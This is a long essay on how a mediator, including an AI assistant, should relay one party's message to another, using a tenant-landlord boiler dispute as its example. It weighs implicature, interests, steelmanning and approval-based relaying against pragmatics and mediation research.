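A presumption about a particular speaker or conversation normally overrides a presumption about speakers in general. Grice imagined a professor who recommends a student for a job by writing only that his English is excellent and his attendance regular. Most readers would conclude that the student is no good. But if they know that this professor values punctuality above everything and rarely praises anyone's English, they should read the same letter as a compliment.

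The interpreter then accepts the reading that best explains the remark, provided no other reading explains it equally well. Macagno and Walton illustrate this with a developer who sued a newspaper for reporting that people at a heated council meeting had called his negotiating position "blackmail". Although the word usually refers to a crime, the court accepted that the speakers were complaining about his aggressive bargaining. This was the better explanation because people in heated meetings tend to vent their feelings, and nobody there seemed frightened of him.

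Macagno and Walton take a test from the courts, under which a speaker is committed to an implied message only if the context leaves no other reasonable reading. This is stricter than asking which reading best explains what the speaker said. When a ship's mate writes in the log that the captain was sober all day, readers will conclude that the captain usually drinks. The mate could avoid being held to that implication only by pointing to something unusual, such as a party at which the rest of the crew got drunk.

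The psychoanalyst Jeffrey Masson's lawsuit against the *New Yorker* shows how a report can fail the test. The magazine quoted Masson as saying that he would have made Sigmund Freud's house "a place of sex, women, fun". He had actually talked about having great parties there and, perhaps in another context, about passing women on to a colleague. The US Supreme Court held that a quotation is false if it materially alters the meaning the speaker conveyed, and thought a jury could find such an alteration here. In Macagno and Walton's view, the reporter's mistake was to present one possible inference as Masson's own statement.

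This stricter test depends less on whether Dana can cancel an implicature than on whether Lee could reasonably have understood something else. People who complain to a landlord usually want the landlord to act, but Dana's remark about the neighbours could be a request for a new boiler, a refund or an inspection. A request for a new boiler explains the remark best, because the neighbours got new boilers and repairs haven't worked, but a refund is also a reasonable reading and fits the sentence about paying for repairs. Dana is therefore committed to wanting Lee to do something, but not to wanting a new boiler. If Dana had asked in May how soon Lee could install a new boiler, that would probably be enough to commit Dana to wanting one.

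Under this method, the assistant can offer the best explanation as its own interpretation, but it should attribute to Dana only what all the reasonable readings have in common. Ordinary listeners may hold people to more than that shared meaning, and courts have special reasons to be strict because a speaker may face damages or prison. But a neutral mediator who will never hear Dana's reply also has good reason to be strict.

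### When people reject what follows from their words

Another problem with the stronger version of the view is that people don't believe everything their claims imply, and they may take a claim back when they see what follows from it.

Suppose Dana had added, "Whoever owns a thing should pay to mend it." Dana owns the washing machine in the flat, and Lee has twice paid to mend it. By that principle, Dana should have paid. But the assistant would be wrong to tell Lee that Dana accepts responsibility for the washing machine, because Dana wasn't thinking about it. Once Lee mentions it, Dana might agree to pay, or might decide that the principle was too sweeping and that they should go by the lease. Dana can't consistently keep the principle and refuse to pay, but logic doesn't determine which of the two Dana will give up.

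Defenders can reply that a commitment is different from a belief. Saying that Dana is committed to paying for the washing machine means that, if Lee raises it, Dana must either accept this or take something back. Changing one's mind is a normal move in Hamblin's kind of dialogue. They can add that argument would be pointless if nobody had to face the implications of their claims. If Dana insists that owners pay for the boiler and won't explain why the washing machine is different, Lee has a legitimate complaint.

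This is a good reply for a conversation in which Dana can answer, but a weaker one for a relay. When Lee draws a consequence in conversation, Dana can accept it or retract something, which isn't possible when the assistant draws it in a message to Lee. Lee will probably take "Dana is committed to paying" to mean "Dana has agreed to pay". The assistant can also end up giving Lee a straw man, a distorted version of Dana's position that is easier to attack. It should ask Dana about the washing machine or leave Lee to bring it up.

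Clear hints are safer to pass on, because a person who drops one usually wants the other side to notice it. Therefore, only the moderate version of the view survives the objection.

### How this view would relay Dana's message

The assistant could write to Lee:

> Dana reports paying for two boiler repairs since March and says some neighbours have had their boilers replaced. I think Dana is asking you to do something about this, most likely by replacing the boiler but possibly by refunding the repairs. Dana ends by writing, "I'm not sure I can go on like this."

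The relay of Dana's words alone lacked the middle sentence, which makes the request much harder for Lee to overlook. The assistant doesn't interpret the last line because no reading of it is clearly better than the others.

The drawback for Dana is that a touchy landlord may resent even a probable request, and Dana may have hinted to avoid that. But the assistant has presented the interpretation as its own, so Dana can still disown it. If Lee replies that a new boiler is out of the question, Dana can answer that a refund would be fine, and Lee has no reason to think Dana has backed down.

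## The view that a mediator should pass on the interests behind a demand

Dana might ask for a new boiler or a refund. Some mediators would want to know why Dana needs it, because they find people's reasons easier to reconcile than their demands.

Roger Fisher and William Ury made this idea popular in *Getting to Yes* (1981), a guide to negotiation. They define a position as something a person has decided on, and an interest as what led the person to that decision. In their best-known example, two men in a library quarrel over a window that one wants open and the other wants shut. The librarian asks each of them why. One wants fresh air and the other wants to avoid a draught, so she opens a window in the next room.

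Christopher Moore's textbook *The Mediation Process* (1986) makes finding interests part of the mediator's job, because parties may hide their interests or be unsure what they are. Besides practical interests such as heating, Moore includes procedural ones, such as having a say in when the plumber comes, and psychological ones, such as being taken seriously.

Unlike a hint, an interest may be something Dana never tried to convey or even thought about. A mediator who passes on interests may therefore attribute to Dana something that Dana neither said nor meant.

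### Why interests can be compatible when demands are not

There is usually more than one way to serve an interest, and a demand is for only one of them. Suppose Dana writes "I want a new boiler before winter" and Lee answers "I'm not buying a boiler this year." They can't both get what they ask for. But suppose Dana wants reliable heating at a predictable cost, and Lee wants to avoid a large bill this year because the roof needs mending.

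| Possible outcome | Does Dana get reliable heating at a predictable cost? | Does Lee avoid a large bill this year? |
|---|---|---|
| Lee buys a new boiler now | Yes | No |
| Lee does nothing and Dana keeps paying for repairs | No | Yes |
| Lee pays for a repair contract now and a new boiler next year | Yes | Yes |
| Dana pays a fixed monthly fee for a repair contract | Yes | Yes |

As long as they argue only about whether Lee will buy a boiler this year, they are unlikely to think of the last two.

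Interests can conflict too. If Dana and Lee each want to spend as little as possible on the boiler, the other must pay every pound that one of them saves. Fisher and Ury recommend settling such conflicts by a standard that neither side controls, such as the law or the market price. But they think people overlook how much they have in common. In their example, a landlord and a tenant both want stability, a well-maintained flat and a good relationship with each other.

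### How a mediator reframes a demand

Reframing a remark means restating it so that it expresses an interest instead of a demand or an accusation. Suppose Dana tells a mediator, with Lee in the room, "I've paid to fix Lee's boiler twice since March. Lee should have replaced it years ago, and I want a new one."

| Step | The mediator's wording after this step | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out the accusation | "You've paid to mend the boiler twice since March, and you want a new one." | Dana said all of this, but also blamed Lee |
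| Replace the demand with its purpose | "You've paid to mend the boiler twice since March, and you want heating you can rely on." | The mediator supplied the purpose |
| Turn the complaint into a concern | "You want heating you can rely on, at a cost you can predict." | Dana complained about paying, and the mediator supplied the wish for a predictable cost |
| Make it a joint problem | "How could the two of you arrange reliable heating at a predictable cost?" | The mediator supplied "the two of you" |

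The mediator can safely guess that Dana wants heat and hot water, because few people want a boiler for anything else. It is less certain that Dana wants a predictable cost. Dana may mind surprises less than paying for something that belongs to Lee. The last step goes against what Dana said, because Dana held Lee responsible and the mediator's question makes the boiler a task for them both.

In return, Lee has less reason to be defensive. A landlord will probably respond to "You should have replaced it years ago" by arguing about the past, but can answer the mediator's question with a proposal.

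### Speaking for a party

Researchers have recorded mediation sessions and studied the transcripts to find out what mediators do in practice. In *The Problematics of Representation in Community Mediation Hearings*, Garcia (1995) found that mediators rephrase, restate or elaborate a party's position. Some go further and do what she calls "replacing the disputant", which means going beyond what one party said and arguing with the other on that party's behalf.

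*Disputing Neutrality* (Garcia, Vise and Whitaker, 2002) analyses a small-claims hearing, one of 30 videotaped sessions, led by an experienced professional mediator at a city-run centre in the American Midwest. Sheila said that she had lent $250 and a CD player to Doreen, a co-worker, and never got them back. Doreen denied having either, and said that Sheila was making the claim to get back into her life. The mediator asked whether Doreen thought that Sheila was doing this "simply to get reinvolved in your life", and Doreen replied "Yes! Exactly!" Although Doreen accepted this restatement, the mediator still argued Sheila's side. She asked in a sceptical tone how that would happen, and at another point challenged Doreen with "Sheila says she has something on a tape!"

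The mediator also put Sheila's feelings into words, saying "It must really frustrate you." She didn't do this for Doreen. Doreen stated an interest plainly when she said that she wasn't angry and just wanted her life to be separate from Sheila's, but the mediator answered "Well, let's see what we can accomplish here" and turned to Sheila. Doreen later accused her of bias, and the mediator ended the hearing.

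Garcia and colleagues leave open whether the mediator was biased. They think she was trying to help the party who seemed less able to speak for herself. They chose this hearing because it led to the first complaint the mediator had ever received, so it isn't typical. But it shows why voicing an unstated feeling or need is risky for a neutral mediator, since the other party will notice whose needs the mediator voices.

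### The first story

Speaking second can be a disadvantage too. *Practice and Paradox* (Cobb and Rifkin, 1991) drew on recordings of more than 30 sessions in community programmes in western Massachusetts and interviews with 15 mediators. In 24 of 30 cases, the second speaker simply denied the first speaker's story. As Garcia and colleagues summarize the argument, the first speaker presents one side as right and the other as wrong, and the mediator then reinforces that framing by asking about the issues the first story raised.

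The count alone doesn't show that the mediators were responsible, because people often respond to an accusation by denying it. But a mediator can make things worse. In the small-claims hearing, the mediator opened by asking Sheila "What's been going on?" When Doreen's turn came, the mediator suggested giving her a chance to "respond" and to say what happened "as she sees it".

The same could happen to Lee. If the assistant first says that Dana needs reliable heating and only then asks Lee to respond, the leaking roof will sound like an excuse. The assistant could avoid this by asking Lee an equally open question about what matters to Lee.

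### Choosing which interest counts

Most people have several interests in a dispute, and the one a mediator picks can favour a particular outcome. Greatbatch and Dingwall (1989), in *Selective Facilitation*, studied recordings of 45 British divorce mediation sessions, covering 15 cases and three mediators, and analysed about 13 minutes of one session in detail.

Paul and Hazel owned the family home, where Hazel lived with their two small children, and a second house let to tenants. Paul wanted to sell both so that each could buy somewhere else. Hazel wanted to stay. The mediator kept returning to a plan in which Hazel would keep the home and Paul would take the second house, and never explored the sale. Greatbatch and Dingwall call this *selective facilitation*. The mediator steers the parties towards an outcome mainly by giving them more opportunity to discuss it, without having to say that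 it is better.

Paul had said he wanted the money because he was tired of using houses to produce income and preferred a lump sum "which I can then go and do what I want with". He also said he had nowhere of his own to live. The mediator took up only the second point, and suggested that he try to get the tenants out and recover the other house by saying he needed it as a home. Her suggestion served a real interest of Paul's, but she had picked the one that fitted her plan.

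The mediator also used Paul's concern for the children against his demand. Paul worried that Hazel couldn't afford to run the family home, and said this would affect the children. The mediator replied, "you're not proposing to take their home away." Paul half agreed: "No, not really. But it's going to put a tremendous strain on the place." As Greatbatch and Dingwall point out, he could hardly have said anything else without looking like a bad father. If challenged, the mediator could have claimed she was only summarizing his position.

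They report that the mediators in their sample regularly favoured some options over others, so this session was not an exception. But they don't accuse the mediator of acting unethically. She was helping Hazel, whom mediators would normally regard as the weaker party, and perhaps the children too. They also don't claim that the couple would have sold the houses if she had explored the idea.

### When a need replaces a grievance

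A mediator who translates complaints into needs may change what a dispute is about, even without preferring any outcome. In *The Domestication of Violence in Mediation*, Cobb examined 30 sessions from five community centres in New England, recorded in 1990 for a project on neutrality.

Cobb distinguishes claiming a right, which appeals to a moral standard that obliges other people to act, from expressing a need, which appeals only to what would satisfy the speaker. If Dana says "Landlords should pay for their own boilers", she is invoking a standard that Lee has either kept or broken. If the mediator turns this into "Dana needs predictable costs", Lee no longer has a standard to break.

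In 22 of the sessions, someone told a story of violence, and in 18 of those the participants ended up discussing needs instead of rights. Cobb uses "violence" broadly, to include loud music and egg-throwing as well as beatings and rape, but she found that the shift occurred however serious the violence was. Deciding whether a conversation has moved from rights to needs also takes considerable interpretation. In one session that Cobb places among the 18, a 15-year-old girl demanded equality with her adoptive parents and more say over things like her bedtime. Her father recast this as "fuller participation", and her mother spoke of privileges and responsibility. When a mediator told her "You hold up your end of the bargain", the girl replied, "Right. Sometimes."

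In another session, both parties resisted a mediator's milder descriptions of an attack. A Muslim doctor had gone to a restaurant to return a pizza with pork on it, and Bob, the owner's boyfriend, attacked him at the door. When a mediator suggested that people might have misunderstood an earlier conversation, Bob said that he had run out and hit the doctor. The mediator then called the attack a "confrontation", and the doctor repeated his story. "I'm here to get my right", he said. Bob agreed to apologize, pay the medical bills and stay away from the doctor. The mediators still hesitated over whether the written agreement should mention "injuries" or only "the incident", and one said that the other wanted "to keep it neutral".

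Bob had a special reason to accept the blame, because he was on probation and wanted to stay out of court. In most disputes, the accused will welcome a milder description. Cobb found that nobody accused of violence in these sessions restored their own standing without a mediator's help, which suggests that a mediator's choice of words matters a lot.

Cobb disagrees with Greatbatch and Dingwall about the cause. She thinks mediators are following the conventions of mediation, which from the opening speech onwards treat the parties as jointly responsible for finding a solution. If she is right, an assistant instructed to look for interests would still tend to leave out blame, even if it had no favourite outcome.

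This could be expensive for Dana. One of the outcomes that suited both sides would have Dana pay a fixed monthly fee to keep the boiler in repair. Dana would get the reliable heating at a predictable cost that the mediator had described, but would still be paying for Lee's boiler, which was Dana's original complaint.

### Offering an interest as a question

Mediators can reply that they ask a party about its interests rather than announcing them, and the party can say no. In interviews published by Civil Rights Mediation, one mediator describes helping a community work out that its frustration was less with one person than with what was happening to its children. Another, Edward Howden, recalls that groups often demanded that somebody be fired, such as the police chief. He would often ask them a lot of questions while they were still preparing their demands.

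A mediator can look for interests without avoiding questions of right and wrong. In *Getting to Yes*, a tenant who discovers that his landlord has been charging more than rent control allows says that his concern is fairness, which can be an interest like any other. Cobb also accepts that someone who says "I need for you to stop hitting me" may be appealing to a moral rule. A careful mediator could therefore ask Dana, "Is it the size of the bills that bothers you, or that you're the one paying them?" If Dana chose the second, the mediator would have no excuse for talking about predictable costs.

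This answers much of Cobb's criticism, as long as the party is free to say no. Paul wasn't, because the mediator worded her restatement so that disagreeing would make him look uncaring. An open question or a choice between several plausible interests is easier to turn down than a flattering description.

The assistant also has to put its question about a party's interests to that party. If it writes to Lee, "Could it be that Dana mainly wants predictable costs?", Lee may well take the suggestion as Dana's answer. An assistant that can reach Dana should ask Dana first, and pass on an interest only if Dana confirms it. With this condition, the view comes close to requiring Dana's approval for the whole message.

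### The interest-based relay of Dana's message

If the assistant can't reach Dana, it can still tell Lee what it suspects:

> Dana reports paying for two boiler repairs since March and says some neighbours have had their boilers replaced. The message ends, "I'm not sure I can go on like this." I suspect Dana wants working heating without paying for more repairs, but Dana hasn't said so. Could you ask Dana what matters most, and tell me what matters to you?

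The assistant writes "doesn't want to pay for more repairs" because this is closer to Dana's complaint than "wants predictable costs" and wouldn't lead Lee to suggest a repair contract to Dana. Because the message doesn't guess at Dana's request, it contains no demand for a touchy landlord to resent, and Lee is free to propose a solution that Dana hasn't thought of. Experiments with AI mediators have begun to test whether this makes a settlement more likely.

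However, both interests the assistant suggested concern the future, and Dana has already paid for two repairs. Lee could satisfy everything the assistant mentioned by offering to cover the next repair, and Dana would still be out of pocket for the first two.

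## The view that a mediator should pass on the strongest version of a position

None of the relays so far gives Lee much reason to agree with Dana, though Dana's message contains the material for a good argument. A boiler that has needed two repairs since March will probably need more, and if the neighbours' boilers were about the same age, this one may be near the end of its life. On this view, a mediator should present a party's case well even if the party didn't. Otherwise Lee may reject a sensible request only because Dana was tired and put it badly.

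People often call this *steelmanning*, the opposite of attacking a straw man. The idea draws on philosophers' accounts of how we understand anyone, and on rules for debates between opponents.

### Charity and humanity

Siantonas (2023), in *Knowledge and Content*, traces the *principle of charity* to a puzzle about names that the philosopher Neil Wilson discussed in 1959. In the puzzle, Charles makes five statements about someone he calls Caesar. He says that Caesar conquered Gaul, crossed the Rubicon, was addicted to a certain Latin construction, was murdered on the Ides of March, and was married to Boudica. To find out whom Charles means, Wilson looks for the person who makes the most of these statements true, and Julius Caesar fits all but the last.

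W. V. Quine applied a similar idea to a linguist translating an unknown language. If her translations make the speakers contradict themselves constantly, she has probably mistranslated them, because a whole people is unlikely to be that illogical. Quine used charity mainly as a check on translations the linguist reached by other means.

Donald Davidson gave charity a larger role. Suppose an interpreter who knows no German notices that Kurt says "Es regnet" when it is raining, and concludes that the words mean it is raining. This works only if Kurt is usually right about the weather, so Davidson proposed interpreting speakers so that they are right as often as possible. He argued that we would have no reason to credit a creature with beliefs if it couldn't tell truth from falsehood. He also thought that people need a background of true beliefs even to be mistaken about something. Someone can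 be wrong about whether there is milk in the fridge, but if they don't know that fridges are cold, they may not be talking about a fridge.

In 1973, Richard Grandy proposed a *principle of humanity* instead. Under this principle, we should assume that other people's beliefs and desires fit together much as ours do, and ask what we would think and say in their place. Interpreting people this way makes them understandable, though not necessarily right.

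The two principles can give different readings of the same remark. In Grandy's example, Paul arrives at a party, looks at a man drinking a martini, and says, "The man with a martini is a philosopher." That man isn't a philosopher, but a philosopher is drinking a martini in the garden, where Paul can't see him. To make Paul's remark true, we have to take it to be about the man in the garden, but if we ask what we would mean in Paul's place, it is about the man in front of him. Anyone might mistake a guest for a philosopher, but Paul doesn't know that the man in the garden exists.

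Grandy's reading is clearly the right one. Davidson could probably accept it too, since Siantonas points out that he made allowance for intelligible mistakes.

Mediators have a practical reason to prefer the principle of humanity. Suppose Dana had heard drilling and written, "The people upstairs have a new boiler." They had only had a repair, but a family on the top floor did get a new boiler. An assistant that knew this and chose the reading that made Dana right might tell Lee that Dana had mentioned the family on the top floor. Lee would then never learn that Dana was mistaken about the flat upstairs. If the assistant leaves the mistake in, Lee can correct it in one line.

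Neither principle requires steelmanning. Davidson wanted interpreters to treat a speaker's beliefs as mostly true overall, but a speaker with mostly true beliefs can still make many bad arguments about a particular subject, such as boilers. He later admitted that "charity" was a misnomer, because the interpreter isn't doing the speaker a kindness.

### Rapoport's procedure and Dennett's version

The rules for debate come from Anatol Rapoport, a game theorist who also worked on resolving conflicts. In *Fights, Games, and Debates* (1960), he distinguished fights, which people conduct out of hostility or fear, from games, in which they try to outwit an opponent, and debates, in which they try to convince one. Rapoport thought that people protect themselves from views they find threatening, so he looked for a way to make opponents feel safe enough to listen. His procedure has three steps:

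1. Each side states the other's position until the other is satisfied with the statement. Lee might say, "You've paid for two repairs to a boiler that belongs to me, and you don't want to pay for a third." Rapoport credited this step to the psychotherapist Carl Rogers.
2. Each side looks for the conditions under which the other's claim holds, which Rapoport called its *region of validity*.
3. Each side looks for what the two have in common, including faults. If Lee thinks Dana is being tight-fisted, Lee should consider whether the same is true of Lee.

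Suppose Dana claims that Lee should replace the boiler. In the second step, Lee might agree that this is right if the boiler is worn out, but not if one faulty part caused both breakdowns. They can then ask a plumber which is the case. Working out when a claim is true also means working out when it isn't, whereas someone who wants the strongest version of the claim has no reason to mention its limits.

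The procedure is hard to follow. In *Remarks on Anatol Rapoport's Paper* (1961), Marshall Wood agreed with the principles but complained that Rapoport hadn't practised them when commenting on Wood's paper in the same journal issue.

Most people now know the procedure from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking* (2013), which the online article *Rapoport's Rules* quotes at length. Dennett has four steps for a critic:

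1. Restate the target's position so clearly, vividly and fairly that the target says, "Thanks, I wish I'd thought of putting it that way."
2. List any points of agreement, especially unusual ones.
3. Mention anything you have learned from the target.
4. Only then rebut or criticize.

Dennett wrote this version from memory of a lost correspondence with Rapoport, and called it "somewhat more portable and versatile" than the original. He replaced the region of validity with a list of agreements, which can be much less informative, and left out the search for similarities. Rapoport's opponents restate each other's positions, whereas Dennett's critic works alone and is preparing an attack. Dennett remarks that a heroic but failed attempt to find a defensible reading can do more damage than an angry review.

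Dennett also asked for more than Rapoport did in the first step. An accurate restatement can satisfy a person, but one they wish they had thought of gives them something new. In *Follow Rapoport's Rules*, a recorded lesson, Dennett admits that a critic can't always get this response. To find out how he had done, he sent a draft chapter to Robert Kane, whose theory of free will he rejects, and Kane replied that the treatment was "extensive and generally fair". Somebody other than the restatement's author judges whether it is good enough, as in the ideological Turing test, where a restatement has to pass for a supporter's own words.

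An assistant writing to Lee doesn't get that judgement, because Dana won't see the message. This also weakens the usual arguments for the rules. Sunstein (2026), in *The Ethics of Argument (with special reference to the Rapoport Rules)*, defends them mainly as a way for critics to show respect for the people they criticize. He adds that critics who follow the rules may be more persuasive, because opponents and readers are more likely to trust and like them. But if the assistant improves Dana's argument, Lee has shown Dana no respect, and Dana has no new reason to trust Lee. Sunstein also thinks the rules may make little sense in response to obvious mistakes or bad faith.

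An assistant could follow Rapoport more closely by asking Lee to restate Dana's position and then asking Dana whether Lee got it right. Rogers thought a neutral third person could help opponents understand each other in a similar way.

### Straw men and iron men

The best reason for steelmanning may be that weak restatements do harm. In *Don't Feed The Trolls* (2014), the philosophers Scott Aikin and John Casey distinguish three kinds of straw man and describe an opposite error, the *iron man*. An assistant could commit any of these errors in a message to Lee.

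| Kind | What happens to the argument | Example in a message to Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Representational straw man | The speaker distorts it | "Dana thinks you should give tenants whatever their neighbours have" |
| Weak man | The speaker picks the weakest of several arguments and ignores the rest | "Dana complains that some of the neighbours have newer boilers" |
| Hollow man | The speaker makes one up and credits it to a vaguely described opponent | "Some tenants think landlords are made of money" |
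| Iron man | The speaker improves it | "Dana points out that a new boiler would save you money" |

A well-meaning summarizer is most likely to produce a weak man, because every statement in a weak man can be accurate. In one of Aikin and Casey's examples, a supporter of local food argues that it needs less fertilizer made from oil, doesn't travel across the country and keeps local farms in business. A critic replies that the fuel savings are tiny and dismisses the whole movement. The critic may be right about the fuel, but hasn't answered the other two points.

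Aikin and Casey don't think distorting an argument is always a fallacy. A music teacher who tells a student that her playing sounds like a tortured cat is exaggerating to help her hear the problem. They object when someone uses a distortion to end a discussion too early or to make an opponent look incompetent.

Mediators need a stricter standard because Lee doesn't know what Dana wrote, whereas the music student knows how she played. In *Straw man*, Aikin and Casey (2017) observe that the tactic depends on an audience that is unaware of the misrepresentation and can detect it only by knowing the correct version. Lee would find it just as hard to detect that a mediator had improved Dana's argument.

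In a typical iron man, one speaker makes a poor argument and another improves it, often for the benefit of an audience. Here Dana would be the first speaker, the assistant the second and Lee the audience. Aikin and Casey think this can be good, because people learn more from a strong opponent than from a weak one, and because groups that others rarely listen to may need a charitable hearing.

Improving on what someone said works well in one of their classroom examples. A student called Alfredo objects to John Rawls's thought experiment in which people choose principles of justice without knowing who they are. He asks how they could tell what would interest them. His professor answers that Alfredo is suggesting that Rawls overlooks how social relations make us who we are. Alfredo probably meant nothing so sophisticated, but he learns how to develop his point, and he can correct the professor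 if she or he has misunderstood him.

### When a better argument misleads

Dana can't correct the assistant in that way, so a better argument could leave Dana worse off. Suppose the assistant tells Lee that Dana thinks a new boiler would be cheaper than more repairs. Lee finds one for £2,400 that should last twelve years, which is £200 a year. Dana's two repairs cost £150 together. If the boiler doesn't break down again this year, repairs are cheaper, and Lee writes back that Dana is wrong. But Dana never said that a new boiler would save money, and the assistant imputed that commitment. Dana complained about paying for repairs, which Lee's calculation doesn't address.

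It could be worse for both of them if Lee finds the argument convincing. Suppose Dana only wanted the £150 back and plans to leave in June. Lee orders the boiler, believing Dana asked for it. Dana gets a few months' use of it and no refund, and Lee has spent £2,400 to keep a tenant who is leaving anyway.

An improved argument can also make the other side look unreasonable. In a television interview in 2012, the journalist Lesley Stahl asked the Republican politician Eric Cantor how his party could oppose all tax rises when Ronald Reagan had raised taxes. Cantor denied that Reagan had. A blogger then defended Cantor by arguing that Reagan had cut taxes overall. This was easier to defend, but it wasn't what Cantor had said, and it made Stahl's correct objection look ignorant. Aikin and Casey conclude that improving one person's argument can make their critic's reply look like a straw man.

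The same could happen to Lee. If Dana mentions the neighbours and Lee replies, "What they do with their boilers is up to them", that is a fair answer to what Dana said. If the assistant then tells Lee's letting agent that Dana was warning about worn-out boilers throughout the building, Lee will seem to have ignored a safety problem.

Improving a position can also hide things the recipient needs to know. Aikin and Casey imagine someone who hears that members of a church have picketed a synagogue with anti-gay signs, and who suggests that the picketers are really worried about the nation's moral fibre. If Lee answers Dana with a rant about tenants and the assistant turns it into a thoughtful point about maintenance costs, Dana may sign another year's lease without knowing that the landlord despises tenants.

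A neutral mediator would also have to improve both sides' arguments, and it isn't clear what it would mean to do that equally. If Lee writes well and Dana doesn't, bringing both arguments up to the same standard means doing much more for Dana. The mediator in the small-claims hearing who spoke up for the less articulate party was accused of bias.

### Choosing a reading without adding to it

Defenders of charitable representation can reply that all these examples go too far. Charity should help a mediator choose between readings that the words allow, but shouldn't supply new content.

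Dana's message needs charity of this kind. Dana wrote, "I have paid for two boiler repairs since March. Some of the neighbours have had theirs replaced." Grammatically, "theirs" could refer to the neighbours' repairs, but nobody has a repair replaced, so any sensible reader takes Dana to mean boilers. The assistant can report that meaning. But nothing Dana wrote can be read as "a new boiler would save Lee money", even if that claim is reasonable.

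This is close to Quine's use of charity as a check. Charity rules out silly readings but often leaves several sensible ones, as it does with Dana's last sentence. An assistant that picks the reading Lee will like best is being tactful rather than charitable.

The rule is less clear about premises that a party left out. A charitable reader will supply a plausible one, but it is debatable whether that counts as reading the message or adding to it. If possible, the assistant should ask Dana. Jackman (2003) gives some theoretical support for asking in *Charity, Self Interpretation, and Belief*, where he derives a version of Wilson's principle from the connection between interpreting other people and interpreting ourselves. If he is right, a charitable reading depends at least partly on how the speakers understand their own words.

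Steelmanning can still be useful. An assistant that helps Dana write to Lee can suggest a better argument, because Dana can reject it before sending the message. If Lee asks an assistant for the best case against refusing, the assistant can give one as long as it doesn't attribute it to Dana. The restriction matters most for a neutral mediator, because Lee has no reason to doubt its account of Dana's position.

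### A charitable relay of Dana's message

A mediator who accepts the restriction but still wants Lee to see the best case for acting could write:

> Dana reports paying for two boiler repairs since March and says some neighbours have had their boilers replaced. The message ends, "I'm not sure I can go on like this." The next point is mine, not Dana's. The repairs and the neighbours' new boilers may mean this boiler is wearing out, so it could be worth asking a plumber to look at it.

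The assistant's argument starts from facts that Dana mentioned, and Lee can test it by following the suggestion about the plumber. Lee may still feel that the assistant is taking Dana's side, so the assistant should be equally ready to give Dana the best case for Lee's answer. If the plumber finds nothing wrong with the boiler, only the assistant's argument fails, and Dana can still ask why a tenant has been paying to repair it.

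## The view that a mediator should pass on only what the person has approved

The mediator has had to guess whether Dana wants a new boiler, a refund or an inspection. Dana knows, or can at least decide. On this view, the mediator should show Dana its message before sending it to Lee, and revise it until Dana approves it.

Besides catching mistakes, approval makes a statement Dana's own commitment rather than an imputed one, so Lee can fairly hold Dana to it. A mediator who follows this rule can therefore pass on a hint, an interest or even an improved argument, as long as Dana has read and accepted it.

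### Rogers's rule

The idea owes much to Carl Rogers, from whom Rapoport took the first step of his procedure. In a 1951 talk, *Communication: Its Blocking and Its Facilitation*, Rogers argued that people fail to understand each other mainly because they rush to judge what they hear. He suggested that the next time his listeners argued with a spouse or a friend, they try an experiment in which each person may speak only after restating "the ideas and feelings of the previous speaker" accurately and to that speaker's satisfaction.

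Under this rule, Lee couldn't bring up the leaking roof until Dana had accepted Lee's restatement, and by then Lee might want to say something different about it. Rogers thought people would find the exercise extremely hard, partly because anyone who really takes in another person's view risks being changed by it.

Angry people find it hardest to restate each other's views accurately, so Rogers wanted a neutral third person to help. In his most ambitious example, the Cold War, he imagined an international group asking Soviet leaders for their views of the United States and revising its summary until the leaders agreed with it. The group would do the same with American leaders, then publish both approved summaries as widely as possible. Rogers hoped this would work, but he was extrapolating from psychotherapy and small groups.

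### The steps of looping

Gary Friedman and Jack Himmelstein turned a similar idea into a routine for mediators, which they describe in *Challenging Conflict* (2008). They call it looping:

1. The mediator asks a party to explain how they see the dispute.
2. The party answers.
3. The mediator tells the party what she has understood.
4. The mediator asks whether she has understood correctly. If the party says yes, the loop is complete. If not, she asks what she missed and tries again.

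Suppose the mediator says to Dana, "You're worried that the boiler will fail again this winter. Is that right?" Dana answers, "A bit, but mostly I don't see why I'm the one paying." The mediator tries again: "You think Lee should be paying for these repairs." Dana says yes. The mediator has checked what Dana thinks without agreeing with it, and can then do the same with Lee, who thinks tenants should report faults sooner.

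The question in the fourth step matters because a less confident person might not correct a facilitator's wording without being asked. Rena, the committee member, did so unprompted when she changed the facilitator's "how to present this topic" back to her own phrase.

Friedman and Himmelstein prefer to keep both parties in the room, so Lee would hear the mediator's first attempt, Dana's correction and the final version. Lee then knows that Dana accepts the final version, which is harder to be sure of from a mediator's report. But if the mediator's first attempt is "You're thinking of moving out", Lee may keep worrying about that even after Dana says no. An assistant working by email can go through the corrections with Dana alone and send Lee only the final version.

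### What a mediator can carry out of a private session

Many mediators also meet each party alone and carry messages between them. Dana might say in private that a refund of £100 would be enough, or that another flat is available from June. Friedman and Himmelstein generally avoid private sessions because the mediator learns things that one party doesn't know and can use them to steer the outcome. Mediators who hold private sessions usually ask, before leaving, what they may tell the other side.

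The Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators, which three American professional bodies adopted in 2005, make this a duty. A mediator may not convey information from a private session to anyone else, "directly or indirectly", without the consent of the person who disclosed it. The word "indirectly" rules out passing on a secret as if it were a guess. If Dana has told the mediator about the £100, the mediator can't tell Lee, "I have a feeling that £100 might settle this."

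Under the same rule, an AI mediator that already has the parties' preferences, as in the refund experiment, would have to ask one party before using their answers, even as a hint, in a message to the other.

The Standards also base mediation on self-determination, which they define as a voluntary, uncoerced decision in which each party makes free and informed choices about the process and the outcome. Dana's approval therefore matters to Lee too. If Lee buys a boiler because the assistant misreported what Dana wanted, Lee's choice wasn't informed.

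Dana's control has limits, because the Standards forbid a mediator from knowingly misrepresenting a material fact. Dana can stop the mediator from mentioning the other flat, but can't have the mediator falsely tell Lee that Dana plans to stay for years.

A person can consent to sharing information without approving the mediator's wording. Dana might say, "You can tell Lee I'm unhappy about the repairs", and the mediator might tell Lee that Dana has run out of patience. The mediator had permission to raise the subject, but Dana never approved that description. The confidentiality rule doesn't require mediators to read their wording back to the party. A mediator can get the party's approval by looping before leaving the room, which means restating the party's point and asking whether the restatement is right. The bodies responsible for the Standards are now reviewing them with AI in mind, according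 to the American Arbitration Association's *AI in the Mediation Room*.

### AI procedures with a review step

The same article describes a dispute over three highway contracts. The parties had produced more than 60,000 pages of documents, the contractor claimed over $34 million, and talks had stalled for more than a year. The mediator used AI to look for overlaps between the two sides' accounts and to find the most valuable items in dispute. The mediator used the results to prepare up to ten questions for each side, and invited each side to review and amend them before the other side saw them. Both sides answered in writing, and they settled for $20 million after two days of mediation.

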